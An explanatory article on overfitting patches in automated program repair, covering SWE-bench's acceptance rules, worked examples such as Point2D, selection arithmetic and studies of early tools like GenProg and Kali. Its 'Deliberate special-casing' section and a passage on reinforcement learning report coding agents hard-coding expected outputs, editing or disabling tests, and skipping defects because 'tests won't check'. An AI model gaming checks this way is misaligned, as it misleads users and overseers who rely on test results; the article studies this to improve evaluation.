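# Overfitting patches in automated program repair: fixes that pass the tests but are wrong

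## What is an overfitting patch?

Automated program repair uses software to fix bugs in source code without a human writing the fix. The fix is called a patch, and it consists of lines to remove from the program and lines to add. Repair tools usually check whether a patch works by running the program's tests. An overfitting patch passes those tests but is still wrong.

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A simple case appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function `kernS` that turns text into a formula, and it used to crash on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The developers fixed the crash and added this test:

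```python
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

The left side runs the function. The right side gives the expected output and serves as the test oracle, which is whatever determines the correct output. Here the oracle is an assertion in code, but it can also be a written specification, a trusted version of the program, or a person who knows what the program is for.

### The repair loop

Most repair tools follow a procedure called generate-and-validate, which *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) divides into three phases. The tool starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails.

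1. Fault localization. The tool looks for the code most likely to be at fault. A common method is to rank lines by how often failing tests execute them and passing tests do not.
2. Patch generation. The tool produces candidate changes to the suspect code. It may delete a statement, copy one from elsewhere in the program, alter a condition, or ask a language model for a rewrite.
3. Patch validation. The tool runs the tests on each candidate and throws away every candidate that fails one.

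The tool then accepts a patch that passes the tests, either the first it finds or the one it ranks highest. The tests are the only part of this loop that represents what the program is supposed to do.

A *plausible* patch passes every test used to accept it. A *correct* patch gives the program its intended behaviour and breaks nothing else. An *overfitting* patch is plausible but not correct. Suppose a tool patched `kernS` by adding a line that returns the expected formula whenever the input is exactly "(2*x)/(x-1)". The test above would pass, but the function would still crash on other formulas of the same kind.

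The `kernS` test is a reproduction test, which fails on the buggy code and should pass once someone has fixed the bug. A regression test checks that behaviour that worked before the change still works after it. Reproduction tests are meant to catch unfinished fixes and regression tests to catch collateral damage, but the special-case line would pass both. Researchers who want to know whether a patch generalizes therefore use held-out tests, which the repair tool never sees and which have no influence on its choice of patch. If the tool revises its patch after learning only that a hidden test failed, that test is no longer held out.

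### From search tools to coding agents

Early repair tools worked from existing tests. GenProg searched for small edits that made the program pass them, while SemFix and Nopol used the tests to derive a constraint on the faulty expression and then solved for code that met it. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, trace how the field developed from these tools to current ones. For much of that time, researchers compared tools on Defects4J, a collection of more than 800 real bugs from Java libraries, each with tests that expose it.

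Most current systems are coding agents, language models that read a repository, edit files and run commands over many steps. An agent typically starts from an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request in ordinary language. Issues rarely come with a failing test, so many systems write their own reproduction test. Agentless, a staged pipeline rather than an agent, generates up to 40 candidate patches for an issue and filters them with a generated reproduction test. The three phases of the old loop remain, but the oracle is now often a model's reading of the issue rather than a developer's assertion. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that such a test can be based on the same misreading of the issue as the broken patch.

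### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the benchmark that researchers have most often used to compare these agents. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (changes that contributors propose to a project) from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests without and with the fix, and kept only those in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the tool receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It does not receive the developers' fix (the reference patch) or the accompanying tests.

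A script judges each submission, and no person reads the patch. The script restores the repository to its old state, installs it, adds the developers' test files, applies the generated patch and runs the tests. The patch counts as having resolved the issue if it passes all the fail-to-pass tests, which are the reproduction tests, and all the pass-to-pass tests, which are regression tests. A test missing from the output counts as a failure. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) observe in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the script runs only the test files that the developers' pull request changed. A patch can therefore break something that a test elsewhere in the repository would have caught.

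The hidden tests are held out from the repair tool, but the benchmark uses them as its acceptance tests, so a patch that passes them is plausible and may still be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers per task. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that even one reviewer had marked as seriously flawed. Both criteria concern whether a task is unfair to the tool. Reviewers could mention tests that let wrong patches through in a free comment field, but they did not grade tasks on this. The `kernS` task received the best possible mark for its tests, although its one new assertion would accept the special-case line described above. "Verified" therefore means that a competent solver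 has a fair chance, but it does not guarantee that the tests reject wrong patches, and the rule for accepting a patch did not change.

### A worked example: Point2D

One of the Verified tasks, sympy-22714, concerns the SymPy class `Point2D`, which represents a point in the plane. Such a point must have real coordinates, so the code checks for imaginary ones and raises an error if it finds any:

```python
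if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

Here `im(a)` is the imaginary part of the coordinate `a`. For the number 1 it is 0, which Python treats as false, so the check raises no error. In SymPy's `evaluate(False)` mode, however, expressions are not simplified. `im(1)` then remains an expression, which Python treats as true regardless of its value. A user reported getting an error about imaginary coordinates after creating the point (1, 2) in this mode.

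A tool called CodeStory produced a patch that puts the check under a new condition, `if evaluate:`. The check no longer runs when evaluation is off, so the problem the user reported no longer occurs. The developers instead kept the check running and corrected its condition, replacing `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`. This raises the error only when SymPy can establish that the imaginary part is nonzero.

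Both patches pass SWE-bench's tests for the task, but they behave differently on the input `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is SymPy's name for the imaginary unit. Wang and colleagues found this input with PatchDiff, their technique for generating tests that expose differences in behavior between two patches.

| Input | Before any fix | CodeStory's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
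| The point (1, 2) under `evaluate(False)` | Error (the bug) | Creates the point | Creates the point |
| `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)` | Error (right) | Creates the point (wrong) | Error (right) |

The buggy program handled the second input correctly, so the generated patch fixes one fault but introduces another. The new fault is harder to notice because the program returns an invalid point to the calling code without an error, whereas the original bug showed the user an error message immediately. It is also hard to spot by comparing the two patches, because both are small and look reasonable, and a reader has to look up how `im` and `is_zero` work to see the difference.

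### The comparison with machine learning

The word "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where it describes a model that does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. In repair, the tests that guide the search take the place of the training examples, the patch takes the place of the model, and held-out tests take the place of new data. (The vocabulary invites confusion, because in machine learning the "test set" is the part that researchers keep back.)

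*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a case that fits the comparison well. One issue in Django, a framework for building websites, was that its administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. A model wrote a patch and a test that checked one small value. The patch failed the test, so the system revised the patch until it passed. The revised code converts the value to JSON and, if the conversion fails, shows the placeholder for an empty field. The developers' hidden test includes a value that has no JSON form and requires the page to display it anyway, so the revised patch fails because it shows the placeholder instead.

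Ahmed and colleagues used ready-made language models without further training, so the code was too narrow, but the models' weights were unchanged. The Point2D case is even less like overfitting in machine learning, because CodeStory had no access to the SWE-bench tests that its patch passed. The patch fit the example in the issue, and the tests checked little more than that example. "Overfitting" in program repair therefore describes the outcome, a patch that is accepted but wrong, regardless of how the patch was produced. A machine-learning model can overfit slightly and remain useful, since its users expect some errors on average, whereas a patch is incorrect if it mishandles a single input that the program is supposed to handle.

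The comparison becomes literal when developers train a model by reinforcement learning and reward it for passing tests, because the tests then shape the model's weights. Ahmed and colleagues connect this with reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. They cite earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which models trained this way disabled tests instead of improving the code.

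### Overfitting and contamination

A benchmark score can also mislead when the model was trained on the answer. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public repositories, and developers train language models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one Django task, reproduced details of the issue and the exact change that fixed it. In another Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

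Contamination, where a model's training data includes the fix, is a separate problem from overfitting. A model that reproduces the developers' fix from memory has produced a correct patch, but that patch is poor evidence that the model can repair bugs that were not in its training data. An overfitting patch is itself wrong, even if the bug is too new for any model to have been trained on it. Wu and colleagues note that the two problems can occur independently, since a new task may have weak tests and a task with strong tests may have its solution in the training data. Using newer tasks therefore reduces contamination but doesn't strengthen the tests.

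### When is a patch correct?

Whether a patch for Point2D is correct is almost a matter of fact, because the program already had a clear rule against imaginary coordinates. Many issues provide less guidance, and researchers define correctness differently. Zhang and colleagues count a plausible patch as correct if it is semantically equivalent to the fix that the developer intended. Wang and colleagues ask whether it satisfies the requirements in the issue without introducing errors. The second definition is closer to what a user wants, but the first is easier to apply because a reference patch usually exists and a program can compare two pieces of code on the same inputs.

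The reference patch is only a stand-in for the intended behaviour. The crudest way to use it is to check whether another patch's text matches it exactly. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed in their code from the developers' version, some of them changing a different place in the program. Comparing behaviour is better, but developers also make incidental choices that nobody asked for, and a patch can differ in these and still be correct.

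Tests taken from the reference patch inherit these choices. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The developers invented that name while fixing the issue, and the issue never mentions it, so a working solution that calls its function something else fails. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. Those tasks were selected as hard cases, so the figure does not apply to the other 362. Still, some correct patches are not plausible, so test results alone do not prove a patch right or wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject working solutions, and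 others have tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass.

People cannot always tell whether a patch is correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 plausible patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. They had the issue, the repository, the developers' fix and an input that exposed the difference, but they still could not tell whether 51 of the patches were right or wrong.

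## Why do wrong patches pass the tests?

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, and the program has to work on many more. A patch passes if it behaves correctly on the tested inputs, whatever it does on the rest. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, use a toy function to show two ways in which such a patch can be wrong. The function should add 1 to the whole numbers from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others, but its condition stops too early. In Python it looks like this:

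```python
def f(x):
    if 0 < x < 5:      # should be 0 < x < 8
        return x + 1
    return x - 1
```

The function gives wrong answers for 5, 6 and 7 and right answers for everything else. Suppose the developers have four tests, for the inputs 0, 1, 6 and 8. Only the test for 6 fails. A repair tool can make all four pass by changing the condition to this:

```python
    if 0 < x < 7:      # f(7) still returns 6 instead of 8
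```

The patch is an incomplete fix, because it repairs some of the inputs that the bug affects and leaves another one broken. Now suppose the four tests use the inputs 0, 1, 7 and 10 instead. This condition passes them all:

```python
    if 0 < x < 10:     # f(8) now returns 9 instead of 7
```

This patch fixes the whole bug but introduces a regression, because the function used to handle 8 and 9 correctly. A patch can also have both faults. With tests for −1, 1, 6 and 8, the condition `-1 < x < 7` passes, although it leaves 7 broken and breaks 0. The right condition, `0 < x < 8`, also passes all three sets of tests, so a tool that uses only test results cannot distinguish it from the wrong ones.

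The special-case line for `kernS` in the previous section would be an incomplete fix, and CodeStory's patch for `Point2D` introduced a regression. The two faults call for different tests. Regression tests can be generated automatically by running the existing program and recording its output as the expected result, because most of the existing behaviour is right. This doesn't work for inputs that trigger the bug, because the recorded output is wrong. Yu and colleagues describe an `add` function that subtracts whenever its first argument is 10. A test generator that tries 10 and 8 records 2 as the expected answer, and a correct patch then fails the generated test. The right answers for the buggy inputs need another source, and often the only one is a single reproduction test.

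### The selection argument

How many of the accepted patches are wrong depends on how good the tests are, but also on what the tool proposes in the first place. Suppose a share *p* of the candidates is correct. A correct candidate passes the tests with probability *s*, and a wrong one passes with probability *f*. Then a share *ps* of all candidates is correct and passes, while a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and passes. The correct share of the accepted patches is therefore

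*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

and the remainder is the wrong-acceptance share, the fraction of accepted patches that are incorrect. The table works this out for 1,000 candidates and a fairly good set of tests, which passes 98% of correct patches (*s* = 0.98) and 15% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.15).

| | Easier bugs (*p* = 0.5) | Harder bugs (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 500 | 100 |
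| Correct candidates that pass | 490 | 98 |
| Wrong candidates | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong candidates that pass | 75 | 135 |
| Wrong share of accepted patches | 75 of 565, about 13% | 135 of 233, about 58% |

The tests are equally strict in both columns. A larger share of the accepted patches is wrong for the harder bugs only because more of the candidates were wrong to begin with. Similarly, most positive results for a rare disease can be false alarms even when the medical test is decent. To keep the share of accepted patches that are wrong at 13% for the harder bugs, the tests would have to let through about 1.7% of wrong patches instead of 15%.

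Tests that are too strict also raise the share of accepted patches that are wrong. Suppose the tests for the easier bugs rejected half of the correct patches, perhaps because they require a function name that is not in the issue. Only 245 correct patches would then pass, along with the same 75 wrong ones, so about 23% of the accepted patches would be wrong.

In practice the three quantities vary from bug to bug and are probably related. A strong model's wrong patches may be nearly correct, and such patches pass tests more often than clumsy ones, so *f* can rise with *p*.

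### How rare correct patches can be

For the early search tools, *p* was very small. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) examined SPR and Prophet, two tools that search the same set of possible edits in different orders. SPR orders the edits by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model trained on past human fixes. For each of 69 real bugs in eight large open-source programs, they built 16 search spaces by varying how many statements the tool could change and which kinds of edit it could make.

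For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 search spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one correct patch, and Long and Rinard found at most four for any bug. Wrong patches that passed every test were far more common, typically outnumbering correct ones by hundreds or a thousand to one. The exception was the PHP interpreter, where the ratio was in the tens. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's larger test suite, which had 8,471 tests, while no other program in the set had more than 773. For three of the PHP bugs, every patch that passed the tests was correct.

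Prophet's results got worse when it searched a larger space of possible patches. Its standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 bugs, and for 15 of them a correct patch was the first to pass the tests. The largest space covered ten times as many statements and more kinds of edit. It contained a correct patch for 24 bugs, but a correct patch was the first to pass for only 6. In some cases the search reached its 12-hour limit before finding any patch that passed. In others a wrong patch passed first, and a tool that accepts the first passing patch would have stopped there.

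Prophet achieved a success rate of 15 out of 19, despite the many wrong patches that pass, by trying the most likely edits first. The *p* in the formula is thus the correct share of the patches that a tool tries, which can be much higher than the correct share of all possible patches. Language models raise *p* further because they tend to write code that resembles a developer's. The ratios that Long and Rinard found therefore don't carry over to language-model tools, as Wu and colleagues also caution. But *p* still falls on bugs that are hard for a given model.

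### What repeated attempts do

Language models give a different answer each time, so a repair tool can generate many patches and keep one that passes the tests. If the tool can't fix the bug, it should report that it found no fix, but each extra try makes it more likely to accept a wrong patch instead. Suppose every candidate is wrong and each has an independent 2% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 40 candidates passes is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. With 100 candidates, it is about 87%.

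Candidates from one model are not independent. If the model keeps writing the same wrong patch, the 39 tries after the first add little to the chance of accepting one. The 2% may also be an average over bugs with different rates. If wrong patches pass 4% of the time on half of the bugs and never on the other half, the chance of accepting a wrong patch in 40 tries averages about 40% across all the bugs. So 55% is the upper end of the chance that an average rate of 2% can produce.

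When the tool can sometimes solve a bug, more tries help at first and then stop helping. The harder bugs in the table above are an example, if the tool picks at random among the patches that pass the tests.

| Number of tries | Accepts a correct patch | Accepts a wrong patch | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 77% |
| 5 | 31% | 43% | 27% |
| 20 | 42% | 58% | under 1% |

After 20 tries, the batch has an 88% chance of containing a correct patch, but the tool has only a 42% chance of accepting one. More tries cannot raise that chance, because only 42% of the patches that pass the tests are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the general case, in which all three quantities can differ between tasks. It shows that the results are close to those of a perfect checker with few tries, but reach this limit with many.

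Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling with real models. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, and gave each model many attempts at each exercise (at least 200 on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP). The exercises' original tests decided which programs to accept. A much larger set of extra tests, which played no part in the choice, then decided which of the accepted programs were correct. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list, and one model wrote this:

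```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The original tests contain only whole numbers, so the program passes, but it turns 2.5 into 2.

The weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the exercises less well and write more fragile code. They may be right, but the selection formula predicts some of this pattern anyway. A weaker model has a lower *p*, so it would have a higher wrong-acceptance share even if its wrong programs were no more likely to pass.

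They also found that programs accepted after many failed attempts were wrong more often than those accepted early. This is odd at first sight, because the model doesn't remember its earlier attempts and each new one is as good as the last. The explanation is that the easy exercises drop out. Their appendix models this with two types of task, using values measured for the model Llama 3.1 8B. On easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, an attempt is correct 87% of the time. On hard tasks it is correct 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results for each attempt, assuming that all earlier attempts failed the tests:

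| Attempt | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| Second | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| Third | 15% | 21% | 58% |

After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two it reaches 97%, even though the model and the tests haven't changed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same trend in mathematics problems, where human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The more attempts a model had needed, the more of its accepted answers were wrong.

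A tool should therefore stop early if wrong patches do serious harm. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as a gain of 1, no program as 0, and a wrong program as a loss of varying size. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though the scoring ignored computing time. With a loss of 10, their theoretical model implies that most of the language models should not attempt the task at all. At lower losses, the best number of attempts varies a good deal because the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for some model families than for others. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

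These results come from 2024 models writing short functions, checked by human-written tests. Current models would solve nearly all of the exercises on the first try, so the numbers are out of date. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it still applies to any task that a model usually gets wrong and whose tests are imperfect.

### When the tool writes the test as well

Ahmed and colleagues, whose Django example appears in the previous section, studied how useful generated reproduction tests are. For each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Agentless wrote a patch, and a second tool, e-Otter++, wrote a reproduction test from the issue and the unpatched code. Both tools used the same language model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. Neither tool had access to the developers' tests, which served as held-out tests.

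With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the 449 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of those failed the held-out tests. With GPT-4o, 176 passed and 58 of those failed.

The researchers then tried to fix the patches that had failed the generated test. The model received the patch, the test and the error output, chose whether to change the patch or the test, and tried again up to 15 times. For each model, this produced another 22 patches that passed. Most of these failed the held-out tests (14 of 22 for Claude and 13 of 22 for GPT-4o).

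| Model | Stage | Passed the generated test | Of these, failed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First patch | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | First patch | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The totals moved by only three or four percentage points because few patches were rescued. About 60% of the rescued patches were wrong, far more than among the first patches, as expected from the selection argument, because the first attempt had already failed on these tasks. Refinement can also make a patch worse by fitting the code to a narrow test, as in the Django case. For Claude, refinement produced a net gain of five tasks. Of its 22 rescued patches, 8 passed the held-out tests, but one of those tasks already had a good patch, and refinement ruined a good patch on two other tasks.

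A model might overfit less if it cannot see the test. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the refinement with the test's code hidden, and again with other information, such as the buggy line, hidden too, so that the model learned little more than that its patch had failed. Fewer patches then passed the generated test (14 instead of 22 for Claude in the strictest version), but 8 of those 14 were still wrong. For GPT-4o, 11 of 16 were wrong. These groups are too small to show whether hiding the test changes the share of wrong patches.

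In another experiment, the models could see the developers' own reproduction tests. Of the patches that passed these tests, 13 of 223 for Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 for GPT-4o (11.3%) still broke regression tests. Claude's 5.8% is not comparable to the earlier 22% wrong-acceptance share, because once the reproduction tests are revealed, the only remaining held-out check is for regressions. Some of the other 210 Claude patches may be incomplete fixes that the experiment could not detect. Seeing the tests helped Claude resolve only 14 more tasks.

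The held-out tests also misclassify some patches, so the 50 failures include an unknown number of good patches and the 179 successes include some bad ones. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and newer models, which solve many more tasks of this kind, would probably have a lower wrong share on the same 449. The study is therefore better evidence that a self-written test is a weak check than of how often current models produce wrong patches.

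### One misreading in both the patch and the test

Ahmed and colleagues did not determine why each wrong patch passed, but some of the tests were not thorough. The generated test typically ran every line that a good patch had changed. For wrong patches, the median share of changed lines it ran was below 80%, so in many cases it never ran part of the new code. A wrong patch can also pass a thorough test if both are based on the same misunderstanding of the issue.

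In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes in agents' written reasoning across 400 attempts by four open-weight models at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A language model extracted 76,537 checkable statements from the reasoning, such as what a function returns or what the task requires, and an agent checked each one against the code and documentation. At least 9.6% were false. Most of these did no harm, because the coding agent noticed the mistake later or the patch didn't depend on it.

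In 188 of the 400 attempts the patch failed the benchmark's tests, and in 127 of those the researchers traced a defect to at least one false statement. They found 182 such statements, of which 69 concerned the existing code, 61 the requirements, and 50 whether a planned fix would work. To check that the statements had caused the defects, they replayed each attempt up to just before the agent submitted its patch and told it the correct fact. The agent then fixed the defect in 162 of the 182 cases. Only 21 of these corrections led to a patch that passed all the tests, partly because other defects remained and partly because the tests did not exercise the affected behaviour.

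One of the tasks shows how a patch based on a misreading could pass the tests. The task was to reserve certain tags for privileged users in NodeBB, a program for running web forums. The reasoning of one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, contains the lines "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact." Its patch therefore blocks ordinary users from typing "locked" but not "LOCKED". NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so a user who types "LOCKED" gets the reserved tag. The benchmark's tests don't cover this case. If the same model had written a test on the same assumption, the test would have checked that the forum refuses "locked", and the patch would have passed.

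In the selection formula, a shared misreading pushes *f* towards 1 for exactly the patches that contain it. It also makes additional tests less useful. If five tests each independently catch half of the wrong patches, only about 3% of wrong patches get past all five. But if all five tests come from the same misreading, a patch based on it gets past five as easily as one. *Verification Trap* (2026) offers some evidence of this. The researchers added a false premise to short programming exercises and used model-written tests to help choose one program from 64 candidates. Going from 5 tests to 30 barely reduced wrong choices on one set of exercises and reduced them only modestly on another.

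Refinement can also carry a mistake from the test into the code. When patch and test disagreed in the IBM study, the model usually changed the code to match the test. Claude changed only the code in 18 of its 22 successful refinements, and only the test in 3. Having a different model write the test may keep the two from sharing a mistake, but an ambiguous issue can mislead both models in the same way.

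### Deliberate special-casing

In all the cases so far, the wrong patch could be a failed attempt to fix the bug. Sometimes an agent instead writes code meant to pass the tests. It may hard-code the expected value for the tested input, edit the test, or change how the program compares values so that every comparison succeeds. This is called reward hacking or specification gaming. The result can look like a failed attempt, since a special case for one input is also an incomplete fix, but a better understanding of the issue would not prevent it because the cause is different.

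Wang, Huang and colleagues describe a borderline case from the web browser qutebrowser, in which the agent had to supply a missing JavaScript array method. Its version makes the method show up whenever a web page loops over an array with `for...in`, which can break pages. In its reasoning, the agent justified leaving the fault in place because "tests won't check", and the patch passed. The agent did most of the work properly, but it used its guess about the tests to decide which defects mattered.

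The clearest evidence of deliberate gaming comes from tasks that have no honest solution. *Truthgate* (2026) summarizes the benchmark ImpossibleBench, which alters coding tasks so that no legitimate program can pass their tests. Frontier models often pass anyway, by special-casing inputs or changing the tests, among other methods. These results don't show how often models do the same on ordinary bugs, where an honest solution exists and is often easier. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on hard but ordinary tasks, frontier models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Some did so even after recognizing that they were in a benchmark.

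*SpecBench* (2026) compares results on visible and held-out tests for larger programming jobs. Every model could pass essentially all the visible tests on every task. The shortfall on the held-out tests grew with program size, and at the 90th percentile it rose by 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. *SpecBench* calls this shortfall the "reward hacking gap", but honest mistakes that the visible tests miss would also produce a gap. Someone has to look at the code or the agent's reasoning to tell reward hacking from honest mistakes.

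## How common were wrong patches before language models?

In most studies of early repair tools, the majority of accepted patches were wrong. The main studies date from 2015 to 2021, and their error rates are now mostly of historical interest because the tools worked very differently from language models. But this research established the concepts that the field still uses, such as the difference between a plausible and a correct patch, and the standard ways of checking patches: manual analysis, held-out tests and formal specifications.

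### Re-running the published patches

GenProg, RSRepair and AE repaired C programs by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs, and AE's developers reported fixing 54 of the same 105. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded the published patches, reran the tests and compared the programs' output with the correct output.

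| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Most of the patches failed tests they had supposedly passed, because of flaws in the test harness, the software that runs the tests and judges the results. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not that the resulting image was correct. For PHP, the harness used the patched version of PHP to run the test script itself, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success. GenProg's developers had reported patches for 28 PHP bugs, but only 5 of those bugs had a plausible patch.

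Patches that failed the repaired tests do not count as overfitting patches. Among the plausible patches, 105 of GenProg's 110 were wrong (95%), as were 40 of RSRepair's 44 (91%) and 24 of AE's 27 (89%). *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) gives a higher range for the three tools, 92% to 98%. That range seems to be the share of attempted bugs without a correct patch (22 of 24 for RSRepair and 103 of 105 for GenProg). If so, it includes bugs for which the tool found no plausible patch, so it is not the share of plausible patches that were wrong.

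Qi and colleagues judged the patches by analysing the code. They also wrote a test that exposed the fault in each plausible patch they called wrong, so other researchers can check these verdicts. It is less clear how far the rates apply to other programs. All 105 supposed bugs came from one benchmark of eight C programs, and 36 of them turned out to be deliberate changes in functionality.

### Kali, a tool that only deletes

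Nearly all the plausible patches removed something from the program. Many looked complicated, but 104 of GenProg's 110 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`. Such a patch can pass when the failing test is the only test of a feature, because a tool can then remove the part that fails without making any other test fail. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let attackers run their own code. CodeStory's patch for `Point2D` similarly turns off a check that should have been corrected.

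To test how much deletion alone could achieve, Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali. It can delete a statement, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early, but it cannot write new logic. On the 105 bugs, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for 3, matching AE and beating GenProg. It searched fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug, while the other tools' search spaces seem to have contained tens of thousands. Deletion is sometimes the right fix. For two of the three bugs Kali fixed correctly, the developers had also just deleted an `if` statement.

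Kali's results mean that a count of plausible patches is poor evidence that a tool can repair programs. Kali is also an easy way to find weak tests. If deleting code makes a failing test pass and breaks no other test, the tests probably don't specify what the deleted code was for. Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2015) used a Java version of Kali to find weak tests in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*.

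Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the harness, added tests that exposed the known wrong patches, and re-ran GenProg on the bugs those patches were meant to fix. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to rule these out, GenProg found no patches. In the selection formula, stricter tests reduce *f*, but they cannot produce correct patches when *p* is zero. The search space of SPR, a newer tool, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg's search space contained only 3 of those patches.

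### Student programs and held-out tests

Analysing every patch by hand is slow, and people can disagree about the results. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used a second set of tests instead. They collected 998 buggy C programs that students had submitted for six small assignments in an introductory course. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had 6 to 9 tests that the instructor wrote from its requirements, and another 6 to 10 that the researchers generated, mostly with KLEE, to reach every branch of the instructor's solution.

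GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) received the instructor's tests and tried to repair the 778 programs that failed at least one of them. The generated tests were held out. GenProg found a plausible patch for 59.9% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, so at least half of the patches were wrong. The study's main measure is the share of tests that a patch passes, not the share of patches that are correct. With so few tests per program, a single failure lowers a patch's score by 10 to 17 percentage points.

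The researchers also varied the tests that guided the repair. When they gave the tools random subsets of the instructor's tests, larger subsets led to patches that passed more of the held-out tests. The origin of the tests also mattered a great deal. According to a later summary by some of the same researchers, patches made with the generated tests scored about 50% on average when judged by the instructor's tests, compared with about 80% for patches made with the instructor's tests and judged by the generated ones.

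One student's program for finding the median of three numbers shows how a patch can damage a program that is almost right. It passed six of the instructor's seven tests and five of the six generated ones. Using the generated tests, GenProg removed part of one condition and added these lines:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one generated test has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happens to be the median. The patched program passes all the generated tests but fails two of the instructor's tests, one more than the original program failed.

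| Input | Correct median | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | No answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Such damage was common in programs that already passed most of their tests, since they had more working behavior to break than faults to fix. TrpAutoRepair's patches tended to do more harm the more tests a program had passed beforehand. On average, GenProg's patches barely improved programs that had passed more than 75% of the tests. Shrinking GenProg's patches to the smallest edit that still passed the tests did not reduce overfitting.

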